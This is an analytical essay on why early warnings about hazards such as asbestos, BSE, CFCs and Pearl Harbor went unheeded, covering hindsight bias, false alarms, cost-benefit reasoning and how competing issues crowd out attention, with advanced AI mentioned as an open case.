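# Why warnings about dangerous technologies go unheeded: distraction, competition and the governance of AI

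## What an available warning is, and what counts as failing to act on it

Many technologies that did great harm had critics who described the harm early. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring the workers who breathed it, and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope, like glass. In 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), with at least 250,000 more asbestos cancers forecast in western Europe over the next 35 years.

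Distraction and competition are two common explanations for why people with the power to act on a warning did not do so sooner. Distraction means that attention and political effort went to other matters. Competition means that each company or state feared a rival would get ahead while it was being careful. People now give both explanations for artificial intelligence (AI) too. There are other possible explanations. Some companies have hidden or attacked the evidence against their products, some experts have honestly doubted the danger, and some warnings look clear only in hindsight. It matters which explanation is right because the remedies differ. A better briefing might help a minister who never read the warning, but a company that already believes in the danger and fears its competitor more would need something else, such as a treaty between rivals.

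### Two definitions

An *available warning* is a specific, reasoned statement of danger that reached people able to act before the harm, or before the commitment to the technology. General unease does not qualify, nor does a prediction without checkable grounds. *Warnings Unheeded*, a study of the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, counts only warnings that were direct, explicit, credible and documented, and still finds 24 between 2000 and April 2007. The number is interesting because looser criteria would have included warnings from people who are habitually pessimistic about banks.

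A warning can be available to one group and not to another. In the 1950s and 1960s, makers of vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, had signs that it damaged workers' skin and bones and the livers of laboratory animals. They kept those signs from other workers and from regulators, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Only the companies had an available warning, so they should be judged differently from the regulators.

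*Governance failure* means that no adequate action followed an available warning, although worthwhile action was possible at the time. Most disputes are about whether such action was possible. One can show a failure over asbestos in Britain without showing that the country should have banned it in 1900, because cheaper steps existed. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing analysis of the 2001 volume, points out that employers and officials of the day could have monitored the health of asbestos workers, but did not do so systematically. By contrast, before 1974 no scientist had proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. The European Environment Agency classes the damage up to that year as a product of ignorance. Regulators who permitted CFCs in 1960 were allowing a harm, but they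 did not fail in this sense because they had no warning to act on.

Whether acting on a warning was "worth its cost" depends on the odds at the time, not on the outcome. In September 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cholera outbreak in London to a water pump in Broad Street, and the authorities removed the pump's handle the day after he recommended it. Most experts rejected his theory that dirty water spread the disease, and Robert Koch did not announce that he had found the microbe until thirty years later. But the European Environment Agency observes that if Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would only have annoyed some residents. Removing it therefore made sense even for an official who thought Snow was probably mistaken. Likewise, a government can be right to forgo an expensive remedy for an unlikely danger, even if the danger then occurs.

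### Four steps from warning to protection

Between the danger and the protection lie four steps, and a failure at any one of them is enough to leave people exposed.

1. *Issue*: someone states the warning in a form that others can examine.
2. *Delivery*: it reaches people with the power to act.
3. *Priority*: those people put it ahead of other things they could be doing.
4. *Agreement*: they settle on action, together with anyone else whose cooperation it needs, and keep to it.

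Warnings in British farming have failed at different steps. When bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) appeared in the 1980s, the failure was in delivery, as the agriculture ministry waited about 17 months before telling the Department of Health. The warning about antibiotics in animal feed failed at the last step. In 1969 the Swann Committee, a panel of experts, advised the government to act at once against the spread of drug resistance and not to wait for more research. According to the European Environment Agency, this advice had influence at first but lost it over the following decades, so agreement did not last.

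Distraction causes failures at the priority step. People have received the warning and nobody has refuted it, but they spend their time or money on something else. Competition can cause failures at both the priority and agreement steps. Within a company or government, people who fear a rival put speed ahead of care. Rivals may each want a limit but refuse to go first, or sign an agreement and then suspect each other of cheating. To test whether competition was the cause, one can ask whether the parties would have acted if they had been sure their rivals would too.

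Obstruction can interfere with a warning's delivery or its priority. People who profit from a product keep the evidence from regulators or, if that fails, make it look too doubtful to be urgent. A case counts as obstruction if somebody who had reason to know of the danger worked to hide or discredit the evidence. In the Japanese town of Minamata, doctors identified a new and sometimes fatal disease in 1956, and investigators traced it to waste from a factory of the chemical company Chisso. The company hindered research into the cause. According to the European Environment Agency, the government put industrial growth ahead of public health and took no steps to stop the pollution. Chisso kept using the process that released the mercury until 1968. Obstruction explains only part of the twelve-year delay, because officials already had a warning about the factory.

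### Telling distraction from ignorance, disagreement and acceptance

Officials are always busy with something, so anyone can blame distraction for their failure to act on a warning, but this is hard to prove. A serious claim requires naming the competing concern and showing that it took staff, money or time needed to act on the warning. The claim is stronger if officials returned to the warning once the other concern had faded.

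*Ignorance* is the simplest alternative to check. The test is whether the people who could act had the warning on a date that can be established. If they did not, they were ignorant, however busy they were. The European Environment Agency separates "institutional ignorance", where the knowledge exists somewhere in society but has not reached the decision-makers, from "societal ignorance", where nobody has it. Better communication remedies institutional ignorance, but societal ignorance requires research.

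Doubt about a warning counts as *honest disagreement* if the doubters gave reasons at the time and then looked for evidence that might prove them wrong. In the mid-1970s American and British officials had the same findings on scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, and on its possible link to a fatal brain disease in people. The US Department of Agriculture decided to keep infected animals out of human and animal food, and the British ministry did not. Taken alone, that looks like a fair difference of opinion about a slight possibility. The later British record on BSE is harder to defend. Honest sceptics would have wanted the results of key studies early, but officials kept citing the absence of evidence of harm when those studies had not begun. Research on whether cows passed the disease to their calves started three years after BSE was discovered, and experiments on infecting cattle with scrapie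 started ten years after.

*Reasoned acceptance* leaves a different kind of record, one showing that someone weighed the danger against the benefit and chose to accept it. For example, governments know that the insecticide DDT persists in the environment and harms wildlife, but the international treaty on such chemicals still lets countries spray it inside houses because it kills the mosquitoes that carry malaria. Even if that choice is wrong, governments did not overlook the danger.

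Disagreeing with a warning and accepting the risk overlap. The European Environment Agency argues that how much proof to demand before acting is a political decision, and that decision determines who is harmed by a mistake. A minister who insists on proof beyond reasonable doubt has in effect accepted the risk of acting late, whatever the minister believes about the science.

### The largest collection of cases

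Many of these examples come from the European Environment Agency, a European Union body that supplies governments with environmental information. Its two "Late lessons" volumes are the largest systematic collection of such histories. The 2001 volume has 14 case studies, including ones on fisheries, X-rays, asbestos and BSE, and the 2013 volume adds 20 more.

For its 2001 volume, the European Environment Agency gave every author the same four questions. When did the first credible scientific warning appear? What did regulators and others do, or fail to do, and when? What did the action or inaction cost, and who paid? What can later decision-makers learn? The time between the first warning and the response gives a rough measure of delay. Most authors could not answer the question about costs, because they were technical experts and not economists. For the 2013 volume, the agency used seven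 questions to structure the case studies and sent them to outside reviewers, as it explains in the introduction.

Researchers had shown by 1897 that benzene, an industrial solvent, poisons bone marrow. The asbestos warning came in 1898, and in 1899 doctors described a skin disease in workers exposed to the chemicals now called PCBs, which later found wide use in electrical equipment. Serious progress in restricting all three began only in the 1960s and 1970s, more than sixty years later. These delays somewhat overstate the neglect, because a warning about one harm does not cover other harms discovered later. The 1899 report on PCBs concerned only a skin disease, while the evidence that they had spread through the whole environment dates from the 1960s.

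The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013) lists seven barriers to timely action, drawn up by David Gee, who started the project. Three concern power and politics: opposition from corporations that fear the cost, short political and financial horizons, and failure to involve the public as a counterweight. The other four concern knowledge, and include the gap between the proof scientists want and the lesser evidence on which a government could reasonably act. Gee also cites Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode, who reviewed company behaviour across both volumes and found that in virtually every case industry believed carrying on was profitable. In the preface to the 2001 volume, which Harremoës, Gee and colleagues edited, the agency's director wrote that missing political will seemed to matter even more than missing information. On that view, the failure in most of the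 histories came at priority or agreement.

Gee's list omits distraction and only implies competition. The European Environment Agency remarks in its 2013 conclusions that industries are "racing to introduce new technologies" without much understanding of the effects, but it does not develop the point. These gaps are little evidence that distraction and competition were unimportant, because authors seldom report what they were not asked to look for, and none of the four questions of 2001 asked what else officials were dealing with or what a company's rivals were doing.

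Gee counts five of the 34 case studies as stories of precaution:

- the European ban on growth hormones for cattle
- European rules on genetically modified organisms
- France's ban in 1984 on tributyltin, a poison in ship paint
- France's ban in 1999 on the pesticide Gaucho
- more doubtfully, the late European ban on some antibiotics as growth promoters

In three further cases, involving vinyl chloride, the pregnancy drug DES and the pesticide DBCP, regulators moved fast once people had visibly fallen ill. Between four and seven patients with a very rare cancer, or with damaged sperm, were enough in each case. It probably helped that such injuries are hard to attribute to chance. But DBCP stayed on sale in Latin America, the Philippines and parts of Africa after the discovery in 1977 that it was making American factory workers infertile.

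### Why failures alone give no failure rate

Five successes in 34 cases, or 15 per cent, are weak evidence of how governments usually respond. The agency chose its cases, on the advice of its editors and scientific advisers, largely because they had gone wrong. All 14 histories in the 2001 volume concern hazards that authorities had once taken to be harmless. The rate at which warnings fail is the number of unheeded warnings divided by the number of all warnings, and the volumes supply only part of the first number. If governments had ignored 30 sound warnings in a century, an editor could fill the same book with them whether governments had acted on 30 others or on 3,000. Heeded warnings also tend to be forgotten, because they leave no victims and lead to no public inquiry. Some warnings are wrong, which is why the 2013 volume includes a review of alleged false alarms.

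The same selection weakens conclusions about causes. Short-sighted politicians appear in many of the failures, but if politicians were just as short-sighted where governments did act, short-sightedness cannot explain the difference. Comparisons such as the American and British decisions on scrapie are more useful, because the same evidence led to different outcomes. The choice of authors also matters, because many had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote on CFCs, had discovered the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of a cancer that asbestos causes. They knew the documents very well, but they were not impartial, as the agency acknowledged.

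Interviews with serving officials avoid part of the problem, because researchers don't choose the respondents for having failed. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy in governments, international bodies, civil society and business. Most thought existing arrangements were inadequate, and several said that better ones would come only after a disaster. We can't estimate a rate from 16 people found through trusted contacts either, but their complaint is about the priority step, where they themselves work.

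### The cases

Eight histories bear most directly on distraction and competition.

- **Pandemics:** health experts warned of a coming pandemic through the 2000s and 2010s, and Covid-19 found most countries poorly prepared in 2020.
- **Leaded petrol:** American health scientists warned against it in 1925, and its phase-out began in the 1970s.
- **The wartime atomic bomb:** the United States began its project for fear of a German bomb, although Germany decided against a full-scale effort in 1942.
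- **Control of atomic energy:** scientists on the American project warned of a nuclear arms race in June 1945, and talks on international control were deadlocked by the end of 1946.
- **Biological weapons:** the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme.
- **Nuclear tests:** the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing everywhere except underground.
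- **The ozone layer:** chemists gave the warning about CFCs in 1974, and governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987.
- **Advanced AI:** this case is still open in December 2026, so a verdict of governance failure would be early, but it is already possible to ask at which step the warnings are getting stuck.

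## Could the warnings have been recognised at the time?

A historian who knows that asbestos killed people can search the archives for the first person to say so, and will find Lucy Deane. An official reading her report in 1898 had to judge it alongside reports of other supposed dangers, without knowing which would turn out to be true. If sound and unsound warnings usually look alike beforehand, then many of the apparent failures in the histories were not failures, and neither distraction nor competition is needed to explain them.

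### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

On 7 December 1941 Japanese aircraft attacked the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed more than 2,400 people, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*. American codebreakers had been reading Japanese cables, and many people asked afterwards how the country's leaders could have missed the signs. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter answered in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the *signals*, the information that really pointed to the attack, had arrived mixed with *noise*, information that was irrelevant, conflicting or mistaken. "After the event, of course, signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, but beforehand it is obscure and has several possible meanings.

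The noise included plausible warnings about other places. The History News Network's *Could 9-11 Have Been Predicted?* (2002) recounts that reports during 1941 had pointed to Siberia, Panama, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies. On 27 November the Navy Department sent what it called a "war warning". The text, reproduced in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, lists the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo as targets, but not Hawaii. So American commanders had been warned of war, but hardly of an attack on Pearl Harbor.

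The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced his doctoral research, which set out to measure the effect of knowing the outcome. In the first experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), people read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group estimated the chance of each of these four endings without learning what had happened. Fischhoff told four other groups how the event had ended, giving each group a different ending, and asked how likely all four endings had been on the evidence of the passage alone. At least three of those groups had been told something false, so genuine learning about history cannot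 explain the results.

Readers who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at about 34 per cent, while those who believed the British had won put it at 57 per cent. For a peace settlement, the figure rose from 12 to 27 per cent. Believing an outcome also changed which facts in the passage readers thought mattered. In later experiments, people could not ignore the outcome when Fischhoff asked them to, and they overestimated how much others had known without being told it. This tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was is called *hindsight bias*.

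The size of the bias remains uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three replications of the 1975 study, of which two failed. A 2021 study with 890 participants found the bias when it repeated the second experiment, but a preregistered 2025 study did not. Even the original figures limit how much the bias can explain. With hindsight, readers rated a British victory 23 percentage points likelier than it had seemed without it. This is a good reason to distrust a historian's feeling that a disaster was obvious, but it does not cast doubt on a dated letter that predicted the disaster and gave reasons.

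Pearl Harbor is also an unusually hard case, because Japan was hiding its fleet and the Americans had only days to find it. The dust in asbestos factories was not hidden, and British officials had decades in which they could have counted sick workers. Noise is a much better excuse for missing a week-long signal than for leaving a warning unchecked for thirty years.

### How many alarms were false

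If officials could not tell sound warnings from unsound ones, many of the warnings that governments acted on should have been false. Critics of regulation say this happened. When the European Environment Agency prepared its 2001 volume of case histories, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases in which somebody had claimed that a government overreacted.

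A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against the suspected danger and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the danger did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulation followed the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
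| Critics had considered only part of the danger | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried a danger of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were also American. The authorities required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, held back the irradiation of food, and in 1971 had farmers plant extra maize for fear of a crop disease.

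Among the cases with a clear verdict on the danger itself, real dangers outnumbered false alarms by 28 to 4. But another 32 cases were unclear, and if all of them proved harmless, false alarms would outnumber real dangers by 36 to 28. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), also disputes some of the 28. He was responding to the study on which the chapter is based, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). He argued that the study's criteria could count a danger as real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner admit that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might get a different number.

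Their definition also leaves out false warnings that governments sensibly ignored. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies later found no link. This is some evidence that officials can recognise a weak warning.

The review seriously weakens the claim that famous alarms were mostly baseless, but it does not establish Hansen and Tickner's broader conclusion that false alarms are rare compared with neglected dangers. Its 88 cases, most of them from a handful of authors, are not a random sample, and neither are the agency's own histories of failure.

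### When a precaution works

Another reason false alarms are hard to count is that when people avert a danger, it can look afterwards as if there never was one. Cynthia Grabo observes in *Warning Intelligence*, a monograph on how intelligence services warn of attacks, that successful warnings may go unnoticed even inside a government.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the Year 2000 computer problem. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest payments or expiry dates. Programmers warned of the problem years ahead, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Some people took this as proof that the repairs had worked and others as proof that the danger had been invented, but the outcome was consistent with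 both views.

Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and many small businesses did far less to prepare than the United States or Britain, yet also had few serious failures. Defenders of the effort reply that these countries and firms relied less on old software and benefited from products that suppliers had already repaired. Engineers found real faults during testing but missed others. In Sheffield, a date error in a hospital computer gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong result from a screening test for Down's syndrome. The repairs to banks, payrolls and hospitals were probably worth making, but a good part of the money spent on checking everything else was probably wasted. It is hard to be more precise because nobody left a comparable set of important systems unrepaired to see what would happen.

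The same difficulty affects the list of 88. Critics of regulation had put both acid rain and ozone depletion on it, and governments had acted against both. An American government programme reported in 1996 that acid rain, at least, had harmed sensitive high-altitude spruce and fir forests.

### Acting on a warning that is probably false

So far the objection has assumed that an official must work out which warning is true. Often that is unnecessary. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *L* the harm if it is, *C* the cost of a precaution, and *r* the fraction of the harm that the precaution removes. Acting pays, on average, when

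*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose scientists warn that a food additive will do £10 billion of harm, and they have a 10 per cent chance of being right. Restricting the additive would cost £200 million and prevent half the harm. The expected saving is 0.1 × 0.5 × £10 billion, or £500 million, which is two and a half times the cost. The government should therefore restrict the additive even though the warning is probably false. The restriction would be worth its cost at any probability above 4 per cent.

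The American swine flu programme, one of the four confirmed false alarms, passes this test fairly easily. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. Hansen and Tickner cite figures that put the cost of the 1968 flu pandemic to the United States at $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its price at any probability of a pandemic above about 7 per cent. At the time scientists had never seen a new strain of flu appear without a major epidemic.

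No epidemic came. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, six of them fatal, and the disease appeared to be more common among vaccinated people. The government suspended the programme and eventually paid $83 million in compensation. Those injuries belong in *C*, but the calculation above omits them. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but by some accounts the officials in charge feared that distribution would then take too long. Hansen and Tickner do not think vaccinating everyone was obviously the wrong decision, given what scientists knew.

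The rule also changes the question about Pearl Harbor. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, reconstructed what a careful naval analyst could have inferred from 27 November 1941 onwards. American listening stations had picked up no radio signals from the Japanese carriers since 26 November. Naval intelligence concluded that the ships were still in home waters, but commanders in Hawaii had written months earlier that a force coming to attack them would keep silent. In the reconstruction, Manila Bay in the Philippines starts as the most likely target by far, at about 86 per cent, with Oahu below 10 per cent. Each further half-day of silence slightly lowers the probability for Manila and raises it for Oahu. Even so, on 6 December the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week is only 2.5 per cent.

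Blum and Paté-Cornell nevertheless find that an alert for Oahu was the best choice from 2 December. They set the cost of an alert at one hundred-thousandth of the cost of a successful surprise attack, so even a tiny probability of attack justifies one. They found no such figures in the documents of 1941 and say that only their own sense of history supports the ones they chose. Hindsight may have influenced that choice, since they knew which base Japan attacked. If an alert had cost a twentieth as much as the attack, a 2.5 per cent chance of attack would not have justified it. But it is hard to believe that putting a fleet to sea for a few days costs anything like that much, and a low probability of attack would justify an alert even if their figures were far off. Regan Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues from Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 that plans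 which depend on an unambiguous warning give policymakers a false sense of security.

### More sound warnings than money

The trouble with the rule is that it is applied to one warning at a time. Suppose that 40 warnings just like the one about the additive reach a government in the same year. Each passes the test, but acting on all of them would cost £8 billion, and the government has only £2 billion to spend, enough for ten. About four of the 40 warnings are true, so ministers who choose ten at random will on average act on one real danger and miss three. There is about a one in three chance that they spend the entire budget on false alarms.

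The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, likewise argue that the usual case for erring on the side of caution assumes that precautions do not compete for resources and that removing one hazard does not create another. Besides having limited money, a government can attend to only a few problems at once.

A cheap investigation helps a great deal. If a £10 million study could rule out three in four false warnings and never ruled out a true one, studying all 40 warnings would cost £400 million and leave about 13, including the four true ones. The remaining £1.6 billion would pay for eight precautions, which on average would catch two or three real dangers instead of one. This works only if there is time for the study, as there was with asbestos and perhaps was not with swine flu.

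### Unlikely catastrophes

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) applies similar reasoning to the largest dangers. He argues that the greater the possible damage, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature*, which had urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and deal with the harm AI was already doing. Price objects that *Nature*'s editors could dismiss the danger only if they were almost certain it was unreal, and that they lacked the expertise to be that certain. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might wipe out humanity.

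Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol had warned managers six months earlier that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail. The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against going ahead. Their managers agreed at first, then overruled them after a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" NASA's management was aiming for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100.

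One objection to Price is that advocates of any cause can make the same argument. If *L* is large enough, *p* × *r* × *L* exceeds any cost, however small *p* is, and nobody can measure a probability of one in 10 million for something that has never happened. Opponents of a precaution can also use the argument by claiming that humanity will need the technology to survive some other catastrophe. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited and that people must choose. He advises studying the immediate and long-term risks of AI together, which may save some effort but gives governments no way to rank AI against pandemics or asteroids.

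His principle is a convincing reason to look into a danger, because reading a report or paying for a study takes little time or money. It is a much weaker reason to take an expensive precaution, which requires some evidence that the danger is likely enough and that the precaution would reduce it. The size of the possible catastrophe is not evidence of either. The *Challenger* engineers had evidence of both, since they had helped to design the part they were worried about, and waiting for warmer weather was an easy remedy.

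### Judging a warning by what people knew

In *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1965) returned to the Pearl Harbor attack and asked what officials knew, or could have known, before it and before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Her question suggests further tests for warnings that were specific and reasoned.

- The warning should have stood out from others of the same period for reasons visible then, such as repeated findings or the expertise of the people giving it. To establish this a historian has to read the warnings that came to nothing as well.
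- The expected saving should preferably have been several times the cost of the precaution, because the estimates of the day could easily be wrong.
- If the evidence was too weak for an expensive precaution, officials should still have used any cheap way of finding out more.
- False alarms should get the same treatment as true ones. Anyone who approves of removing the Broad Street pump handle should hesitate to condemn Ford for ordering a vaccine against a pandemic that never came.

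## Limited attention: how one issue pushes out another

A government may have enough money for ten precautions but only enough time to consider three. Ministers, committees and newspapers each have an *agenda*, the short list of problems they are seriously dealing with at a given moment. A warning that never gets onto an agenda is unlikely to lead to action, even if the remedy is cheap. *Crowding out* happens when one problem loses attention or action because an unrelated one takes its place. Social scientists have theorized about this since around 1970. They began measuring its effect on government decisions more recently, mostly for small decisions over a few days or weeks.

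### Four accounts of scarce attention

The economist Herbert Simon set out the basic argument in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, he wrote, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information similarly uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information, including the time spent on it, falls on the reader. Simon suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including their reading time. The answer usually alarmed them, but they kept their subscriptions.

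Simon concluded that a new office reduces the demands on the rest of an organisation's attention only if it takes in more information than it sends out. This is awkward for people who issue warnings, because an advisory body that produces a monthly report adds to the minister's reading unless it also spares the minister other reading.

Anthony Downs, another American economist, described a five-stage *issue-attention cycle* in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). In this cycle, public concern about a problem rises suddenly and then fades, usually before anyone has solved it. His main example was the environment, which had changed much more slowly than American opinion about it.

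1. *Before the problem is recognised.* Conditions are bad, often worse than they will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. *Alarm and enthusiasm.* Dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, make the public take notice. People are confident that the country can solve the problem soon.
3. *Counting the cost.* People realise that a solution would be expensive and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people like having one.
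4. *Decline.* Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others are bored. By now another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. *Afterwards.* The problem gets only occasional attention, though more than it did before the cycle began. Agencies and programmes that the government set up at the height of concern mostly carry on.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle under three conditions: most people do not suffer from it, a majority or a powerful minority benefits from its causes, and it is not exciting, or no longer is. Asbestos dust in factories met all three. A rival issue has only a minor role in this account, because the public has already begun to lose interest over the cost before the rival draws its attention. Removing the rival might therefore not bring the interest back.

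The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk gave competition a much larger role in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988). They described public debate as a set of arenas, such as the news media and the branches of government, each with a limited *carrying capacity*. A news programme lasts half an hour, and a committee can hold only so many hearings. Unless the capacity grows, one problem can gain attention only if another loses it. A few problems get a great deal of attention, while the great majority get almost none. Problems that provide continuing drama do best, and success in one arena helps a problem in the others.

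A food scare in 2000 looks like an example. Campaigners had a laboratory test some taco shells, and it found StarLink, a genetically modified maize that American regulators had approved only for animal feed. The *Washington Post* reported this on 18 September, and Kraft recalled the shells four days later. But a very close presidential election was under way, and it ended in a dispute over the count in Florida. Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, think the election drew attention away from any political consequences. They also note that editors gave the story mostly to business and science reporters, which may have limited its prominence even without the election. In late December, after the Supreme Court had ended the recount, news reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of the contamination as early as 1997.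 Even then the press did not treat it as a political scandal, so the election can hardly be the whole explanation.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that a small circle of officials, experts and companies usually controls an issue while everyone else ignores it, an arrangement they called a policy monopoly. Nisbet and Huge recount that American policy on nuclear energy, tobacco and pesticides began this way, with much enthusiasm for the industries concerned. Opponents eventually gave each issue a worse image and got decisions moved from specialist agencies to openly political bodies such as Congress. Policy could then change a lot in a short time. In later work, Baumgartner and Jones argued that governments underreact to mounting evidence for years and then overreact once they look at it. As evidence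 they pointed to public budgets, in which most yearly changes are tiny but huge ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

The four accounts are compatible, and a single issue could illustrate all of them. They differ in what they lead one to expect.

| Account | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Simon | Issuing more warnings can make it less likely that anyone acts on a given one |
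| Downs | Concern fades once people see what a solution would cost, even if no rival issue appears |
| Hilgartner and Bosk | A problem loses its place when an unrelated one arrives, even if nobody has changed their mind about it |
| Baumgartner and Jones | Policy barely moves for years and then moves further than the latest evidence justifies |

### What remains after the peak

Downs relied on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by counting changes in the organisation of the American federal government. Peters and Hogwood used official manuals to list 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. They sorted these into 15 policy areas, plus a category for the rest, and looked for peaks.

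Almost every area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times: public works in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. Peters and Hogwood also compared 12 of the areas with opinion polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven areas the government was most active in the same decade as public concern was highest, and in four it was most active in the following decade. Welfare was the only area where the government's peak came first.

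Downs had also claimed that a problem gets more attention after its cycle than before. In areas where Peters and Hogwood could compare the two periods, activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade, but the difference varied a good deal between areas. The government made 28 changes in welfare from 1933 to the end of the 1950s and 25 in the much shorter period after 1969. In transport it made 59 changes before the peak and 22 after it, which is slightly fewer per year after the peak.

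Much of the later activity consisted of replacing existing organisations, sometimes soon after they had been set up in a hurry, so this is not proof that the organisations themselves survive. In commerce, 38 per cent of the changes in the 1930s were replacements, compared with 76 per cent in the 1940s. Downs's own example of survival was the Office of Economic Opportunity, founded for President Lyndon Johnson's "War on Poverty" and still running in 1972. Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981, although Head Start, the programme for poor children that the Office had begun, outlived both. The government's involvement in a problem seems to last longer than any particular body. The counts also don't measure whether the new organisations did any good.

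### Disasters that coincided with the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. On the same day a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the American ambassador did not declare the storm a disaster, which would have entitled the victims to American aid. A similar storm had struck India about a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that storm, and two days later the ambassador declared it a disaster.

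*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) introduces the best-known measurement of crowding out with this pair of storms. Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The networks reported roughly one in ten of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five. Comparing reported with unreported disasters would prove little, because terrible disasters attract both journalists and aid, so they needed something that affected the news but was unrelated to how badly the victims needed help.

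They found two such things. One was the Olympic Games, which took place 18 times in the period and produced an average of 3.6 network news stories a day. The other was *news pressure*, the number of minutes that a typical evening news programme spent on its first three items. News pressure reached 16 and a half minutes, over half the programme, on the day in October 1995 when a jury acquitted the former football star O.J. Simpson of murder.

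A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to be on the news, and 5 or 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American relief.

These numbers also give a rough idea of how much coverage matters. If busy news keeps 4 in every 100 disasters off the air, and 3 in every 100 go without relief as a result, then coverage would have brought relief in about three-quarters of the disasters that were kept off the air. Eisensee and Strömberg's fuller calculation puts this effect at about 70 percentage points, but they also conclude that coverage raises the chance of relief by no more than about 16 points on average.

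Both figures can be right because they describe different disasters. In a hypothetical set of 100 disasters, ten are so terrible that they will get coverage and aid whatever else is happening, and 75 are so small that they will get neither. Only the other 15 can lose news coverage to the Olympics. If coverage makes the difference for 70 per cent of those 15, ten or eleven disasters receive aid because of it. The average effect across all 100 is then about 10 percentage points, although the effect on the borderline cases is 70.

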